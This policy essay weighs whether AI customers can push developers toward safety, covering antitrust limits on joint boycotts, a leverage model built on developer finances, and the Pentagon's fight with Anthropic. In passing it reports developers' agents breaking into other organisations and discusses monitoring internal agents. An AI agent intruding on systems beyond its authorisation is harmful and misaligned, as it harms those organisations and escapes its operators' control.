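The complaint's economic argument doesn't depend on politics. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* quotes the FTC's argument that competition would have driven the agencies to develop cheaper and better tools, and that agreeing on one standard removed this incentive.

The three agencies settled on the day the FTC filed its complaint, without admitting liability, so no court tested the argument at trial. Omnicom was already under a similar order from September 2025, which the FTC had made a condition of Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic. Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, settled with the FTC later in 2026. The April orders last ten years. According to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026), they allow an agency to use an exclusion list that an individual client has expressly requested, but not to offer that list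 to other clients. *FTC Focus* describes the same pattern in finance, insurance and technology, wherever competitors agree on a "responsible" standard that shuts out certain firms.

Much of the trouble came from the members' own statements. One executive had described a trade body as a place where agencies check "their competitive relationships at the door". The body closed in 2024, but the matter continued because the FTC found messages about waiting to see how the political situation developed.

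The advertisers themselves have done better in court so far. Elon Musk's company X sued the World Federation of Advertisers in 2024 and later added companies including Mars, CVS and Lego, alleging that they had organised a boycott after Musk bought the platform. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports two of her reasons, that X hadn't alleged the boycott was meant to help a competing platform corner the market and that the advertisers hadn't tried to stop anyone else from buying. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as writing that X's only asserted harm was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors over X".

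That reasoning would help a group of banks that stopped using a developer's agents and left everyone else free to buy them. But it may not survive X's appeal. X dropped its claims against the Federation in July, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*, but is appealing the rest of the ruling. The US Justice Department supports the appeal, as Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*. The law professor John Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae*, argues that when buyers bargain jointly, the harm falls directly on the seller, whether or not a rival benefits. The American Antitrust Institute takes neither side on the outcome, but says in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* that the judge confused whether the boycott reduced competition with whether X suffered the kind of injury that lets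 a company sue. In November, the brands asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Perlman (2026), in *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

The agencies sold brand-safety services and, according to the FTC, stopped competing on the quality of those services, while the advertisers were buying for themselves. A bank that uses AI in its own business resembles an advertiser, while a cloud provider that resells models or a company that sells AI assurance is closer to an agency. Some PACT AI members sell assurance, so it would be safer if those members had no vote on a common minimum for developers.

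The FTC also investigated NewsGuard, which scores news websites on nine published criteria and sells the results to advertisers and AI companies. According to NewsGuard's account in WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, received 20 out of 100 for its website and urged officials to act against NewsGuard. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded records in May 2025 and withdrew the demand in April 2026, after NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages. In October, NewsGuard was still arguing before an appeals court about the harm from the investigation and the Omnicom order, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

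NewsGuard faced a long and expensive investigation even though its criteria were open. Free-speech law gives raters some protection, and a court blocked a similar FTC demand to the campaign group Media Matters. Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* that the FTC later promised never to repeat the demand. But customers who agree to stop buying from a supplier can't rely on free-speech protection as easily as a rater who publishes an opinion. An AI rating scheme could also face renewed opposition from Musk, because he controls xAI, which already gets low safety ratings.

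### Safer designs and what they give up

The table compares four ways for customers to cooperate. The risks are approximate, and customers would need advice for each country and each group of members.

| Design | Legal risk | What customers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inspection report, separate decisions | Lowest | The developer can't tell how many customers will act |
| Model contract clause that each customer may adopt, change or ignore | Low | Developers can persuade weaker customers to drop it |
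| Agreed minimum, with each customer choosing the consequence | Moderate | Some customers may only send a warning |
| Binding agreement to stop buying | Highest | Little force over the developer, but perhaps some members, as the Accord found |

The 50 banks might still do enough if each decides separately. If 35 of them read the report and suspend the agents, the developer loses £70 million and should make the repair. But if it expects only 20 to act, it will wait. Each bank should record its own reasons in case it has to show that it decided independently. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform* reports that the advertisers argued they had each reacted independently to changes at X.

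Published criteria make a hidden motive less plausible and show a developer what it has to fix. They also let the developer prepare for the inspection, so the inspectors should publish the standard but not which samples they will choose. A right of appeal guards against mistakes and influence by rivals, but it gives a careless developer more time unless restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

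If customers agree on a minimum, they should keep it narrow. A refusal to allow inspection, or a failure to monitor internal agents, is easier to defend as a reason to suspend a developer than a low overall rating that depends on how someone weighted the criteria. The group should never discuss prices or future purchases. In the United States, it can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop a developer from suing.

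Customers can recover some of the force of a joint threat through their own contracts. A rater could publish a model clause that automatically suspends certain uses after a defined finding, unless the customer waives the suspension in writing. Each bank would decide alone whether to ask for the clause. The rater must not go from bank to bank promising that the others will sign, because a court could treat that as organising a secret agreement. But the developer knows which banks have the clause, because it signed the contracts. Once 31 of them have it, the developer can work out that ignoring the finding would probably cost more than the repair, even though the banks have promised each other nothing.

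## When buyers have leverage over an AI developer

The 50 banks in the earlier example could cost a developer £100 million because they all acted and the developer couldn't sell the freed capacity to anyone else. Neither condition is likely to hold fully. A simple inequality shows how much the threat shrinks under more realistic assumptions. A developer that cares only about profit will meet its customers' requirement if

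M × s × a × d × (1 − r) > C

- M is the developer's yearly gross margin, the revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.
- s is the share of that margin that comes from buyers who use the rating.
- a is the chance that these buyers act when the developer fails.
- d is the fraction of their spending that they can move.
- r is the fraction of the lost business that the developer can replace by selling the capacity to others.
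- C is the cost of complying.

This is an illustration, not an established model, and anyone who uses it has to guess several of the terms. Suppose M is $20 billion, s is 0.3, a is 0.5, d is 0.4 and r is 0.5. The developer then expects to lose

$20 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $0.6 billion a year

The developer would pay for a change that cost $500 million a year, but not one that cost $1 billion. If nobody else wanted the capacity (r = 0), the expected loss would double to $1.2 billion. If other buyers would take half the capacity but customers were much more likely to act (a = 0.9), the expected loss would be $1.08 billion.

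Because the terms are multiplied together, a single very small one can make the threat ineffective. For example, even customers who are certain to leave have no leverage over a developer that has equally profitable customers waiting to replace them. How long the loss would last also matters. A one-off repair costing $1.5 billion would be worth making if it prevented a loss of $0.6 billion a year for three years, or $1.8 billion in total.

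### What developers earn, and from whom

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so outsiders now know more about its finances than about OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.29 billion. Anthropic kept about 66 percent of that after paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. At that rate, it would keep about $21 billion over a full year, close to M in the example. But Anthropic's rapid growth has already made that figure out of date. Its third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that pace and with the same margin, M would be about $45 billion.

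The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that when a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. A rating scheme should use the amount after the partner's cut, because that is all the developer can lose.

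Anthropic and OpenAI now depend mainly on business customers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses, up from about 30 percent (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). A customer rating would therefore have had much less leverage over OpenAI a year ago.

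But few of these customers are large enough to matter much on their own. By September, around 250 had each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the previous 12 months. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) puts the five biggest customers at about a quarter of this year's revenue, with none above 10 percent. Fifty banks that each spent £12 million a year would account for only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. With s at 0.01 instead of 0.3, the expected loss in the example falls from $600 million to $20 million.

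A scheme could reach 0.3 only with very many ordinary companies or a few giants. The giants would be awkward members. Meta and Microsoft became huge customers of Anthropic but have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). They also build models, so they would be judging a competitor.

The cloud providers could change s more than anyone else. Resales by Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If all three required a minimum rating before they would sell a model, s could approach 0.5 without any bank joining a scheme. But they have little reason to do this, because they collect fees on the sales, supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested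 in the company. Amazon's stake is about 9 percent. An agreement among the three would also raise the competition-law objection that rivals were deciding who could reach the market.

### Whether customers would act

The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of whether customers punish AI developers. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face was public knowledge for much of the quarter, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue each grew by almost half from the previous quarter. Some customers may have restricted their use without announcing it, and revenue might otherwise have grown faster. But if many customers punished either company, the effect was too small to show in its sales.

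Customers have reacted more visibly to price. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies looking at cheaper models. An AI consultant had said that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on unpopular models and on how long the company kept data from customers who used its Fable model. These problems all affect customers directly.

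So 0.5 looks optimistic for customers who don't plan their response until a developer fails. The automatic suspension clauses described earlier would help, because a purchasing manager would then have to justify continuing to buy rather than stopping.

### How much spending customers can move

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to Kahn's report on the company's prospectus. But Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year deals with minimum spending by offering discounts, and in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

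The split of spending between the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, has also changed quickly. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis by OpenRouter of about 120,000 companies that use both developers' tools. Anthropic's share of these companies' spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half by September. Total spending was growing, so part of this change came from new projects going to OpenAI rather than existing ones moving. Large companies already use both suppliers. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has a partnership with OpenAI and early access to Anthropic's cybersecurity models.

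Other evidence suggests that many companies would struggle to leave. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service the next day. Zapier sells software for connecting different suppliers' tools, so it stands to gain when companies worry about depending on one supplier. Its question was also about losing the whole service overnight, whereas customers responding to a rating would normally have months to move some of their work.

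In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for everyone to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for the loss of any supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. Customers can therefore raise d themselves before a developer fails, by testing substitutes and keeping their prompts, workflows and tests in a form that another developer's model can use.

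Buyers may be able to put pressure on a developer without moving much of their existing work. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Suppose a bank spends $10 million this year and had planned to spend $30 million next year. If it freezes its spending after a bad rating, it withholds two-thirds of what the developer expected, and no employee has to give up a working tool. A freeze therefore has much more effect while demand is growing than it will in a mature market.

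Open models give buyers another alternative. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that customers kept paying it for the work they valued most.

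These alternatives help a buyer who wants a lower price more than one who wants a safer developer. A customer could easily leave a mediocre developer for a worse one, because open models have done badly in safety comparisons, and that would teach both developers that price matters more than the rating. Switching between the leading developers has the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both had agents break into other organisations, so leaving one for the other over this fault would have achieved little. For any fault that all the good suppliers share, d is close to zero unless customers will do without the models for that task.

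### Scarce computing power

A shortage of computing power helps developers resist pressure from customers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. If 50 banks stop using Claude during such a shortage, Anthropic can serve the companies that were waiting, and r may be close to 1. Anthropic would then suffer almost no harm, although the banks would be somewhat worse off.

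This could change during 2027. Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. It owes much of that money whether or not customers use the capacity. If new data centres open faster than demand grows, Anthropic will have fewer customers waiting and more bills to cover, and r will fall. Price cuts may be an early sign. Anthropic lowered its Opus prices by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI cut prices much more in July. But some of the deals are flexible. Anthropic can give up its capacity from SpaceX's AI business with 90 days' notice from early next year, so it could shed part of any surplus.

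When a customer leaves, a developer can use the freed computers itself, even if it has no other customers. Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its computing in the first half to serve customers, and most of the rest for training, research and internal use. It treats all its computing power as one shared pool. So customers who leave because they're worried about a developer's internal agents may free up computing power for more of them. The developer would still lose the revenue, but the contract should not treat lost sales as a substitute for the repair.

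### What different requirements would cost

C varies far more than the other terms. An inspection at the second of the four assurance levels might cost $1 million or a few million. In the example, the small group with s at 0.01 threatens a loss of $20 million, several times as much. The developer's cost is higher than the inspector's fee, because staff have to prepare and secrets could leak. Even so, fifty committed customers could plausibly win an inspection, a register of models or prompt notice of incidents.

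Delaying a new model can be expensive. Anthropic paused the training of its next base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that such pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The concern is reasonable, since more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If a month's delay cost the developer in the example half a month's margin, C would be about $0.83 billion. Customers could then get the delay by threatening a loss of $1.08 billion, but not $0.6 billion.

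Anthropic chose its pause without any such threat from customers, which points to a weakness in the inequality's assumption that a developer wants only profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. After the flotation, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Such a developer may make an unprofitable repair or refuse a profitable demand, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's.

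### Why a buyer would pay to protect other people

Suppose a theft of model weights could do £20 billion of damage, of which one bank would bear £10 million. If the bank suspended its agents, the developer would be slightly more likely to improve its security, and the chance of the theft would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. The public's expected saving would be £20 million, and the bank's would be £10,000. But suspending the agents would cost the bank £300,000, so it keeps them. The bank would break even only if it bore £300 million of the damage.

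Liability law could change this calculation, but mostly for harm that the bank's own agents cause. If an agent wrongly closes customers' accounts and the bank has to compensate them, the bank has a direct reason to buy a more reliable agent. It would be strange to make the bank pay because thieves stole model weights from its supplier. A law that made the developer pay would be fairer and wouldn't depend on pressure from customers.

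Contracts can also weaken a buyer's motive to vet a developer. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers, to keep up sales, have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customers' losses. An indemnified customer has less reason to read an inspection report, although the provider has more reason to avoid the losses.

An insurer may care about a developer's conduct more than any single customer does. If it covers 100 companies that all use the same model, one fault could bring 100 claims at once. Tomei and colleagues point out that shared AI components could spread failures across industries. They also cite cyber insurance, where good security lowers the premium. An insurer could similarly charge less to companies that avoid badly rated developers. If the bank's premium were £1 million and it got a 30 percent discount for avoiding such a developer, the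 discount would cover the £300,000 cost of suspending its agents.

This works only if the policies cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide quickly whether to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude such risks. They also recommend requiring frontier developers that sell to the public sector to have explicit AI cover.

Regulating the buyers would probably do more. If a financial regulator required every bank to use an inspected developer for important work, no bank would lose business to a rival that ignored the rating, and both s and a would rise. In Europe, a regulator could build on banks' existing duties under DORA, though the rule would share DORA's focus on risks to the financial system.

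Governments also buy AI, and unlike a bank, they have a duty to the people an accident would harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. But governments have other aims too. In 2026, the most determined attempt by a customer to change an AI developer's policy came from the US military, which wanted fewer restrictions.

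### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's court filing, reports that in September the department insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

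The administration's response went far beyond ending a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, on 27 February and 3 March. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military". The court described the record the government submitted to justify this as "slim".

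The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 27 August, the California court set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith didn't fit that description, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

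The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on the company's actions rather than its motives. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

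Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse.

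The military has a reasonable argument against letting suppliers control lawful uses of their technology. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that such control by an important supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces. Many people would also prefer that elected officials, not a company, decide how a country fights. But a customer with this objection can buy from someone else. The California case was about whether the government could also punish the supplier.

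The Pentagon's own purchases gave it little leverage, because government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. It put more of that revenue at risk by involving its contractors, many of which buy far more AI for their ordinary business than the department did. Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it kept the two restrictions. It may have thought that giving way would do more harm by damaging its reputation and driving away staff, or it may have refused on principle. Anthropic could afford to refuse because demand elsewhere was strong. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier.

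Private customers can't order other companies to join a boycott, and trying to would break competition law. But they can set terms for their own suppliers. A bank can require its software suppliers to use an inspected AI developer on the bank's projects, much as the Pentagon may now keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

The dispute also shows that large customers can make conflicting demands of a developer. If a group of hospitals wanted tighter restrictions on a model, the military might object to them. But most of what a developer rating would cover, such as guarding the weights and monitoring internal agents, doesn't limit what the military can do with the finished product. The military also has good reasons to want a supplier whose weights are hard to steal.

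### The sceptics' case

Customers have little or no leverage over some AI developers. Safe Superintelligence isn't trying to sell to businesses, so M is close to zero and customers have nothing to threaten it with. Only governments, investors or suppliers of computing power could put pressure on a company with no customers. Google and Meta do sell AI, but they also have enormous advertising businesses, and Google sells cloud computing. A loss that worried Anthropic, which gets substantially all its revenue from AI, might matter much less to them. Google is easier to pressure, because a large company that buys cloud computing from it can raise AI safety when that bigger contract comes up for renewal.

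Even developers that depend on sales can survive for a long time without profits. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Neither would go bankrupt over $600 million a year, but customers don't need to threaten bankruptcy. If a repair costs $100 million and refusing it costs $600 million, a company saves $500 million by making the repair, whether it is rich or poor.

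Investors' patience also depends partly on customers. In its latest funding round, OpenAI first sought $30 billion, raised less than half of that, and then lowered its target to $20 billion. It would not want to tell investors during such a round that several large banks had suspended their use of its agents. Anthropic has told its own investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for its computing commitments. A visible loss of customers could therefore cost either company investment as well as sales, and the inequality leaves out the lost investment.

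A harder objection is that AI's most valuable use may soon be inside the company that develops it. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that believed it was a year from closing the loop would see little point in slowing down to satisfy a customer such as a bank. Customers would then have the least influence when the internal models were most dangerous. This objection may well be right about the last stage of such a race, which is a reason to obtain inspection rights and better security now, while developers still need revenue to pay for the next generation of computers.

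Sceptics can also argue that customers' demands would hold back the developers that comply and help the others. Anthropic itself warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them. If a requirement is expensive, most of C may be business the developer expects to lose to faster rivals. Customers can reduce this part of the cost by setting the same requirement for every developer they buy from. For example, a month of security work might cost a developer $830 million if it acted alone, including $600 million of business lost to rivals that didn't stop. A common requirement would cut that cost to about $230 million. Customers could then succeed by threatening a loss of $600 million, which would be too small a threat if only one developer faced the requirement. The reduction would be smaller if an important rival sold mainly to consumers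 or to customers outside the scheme.
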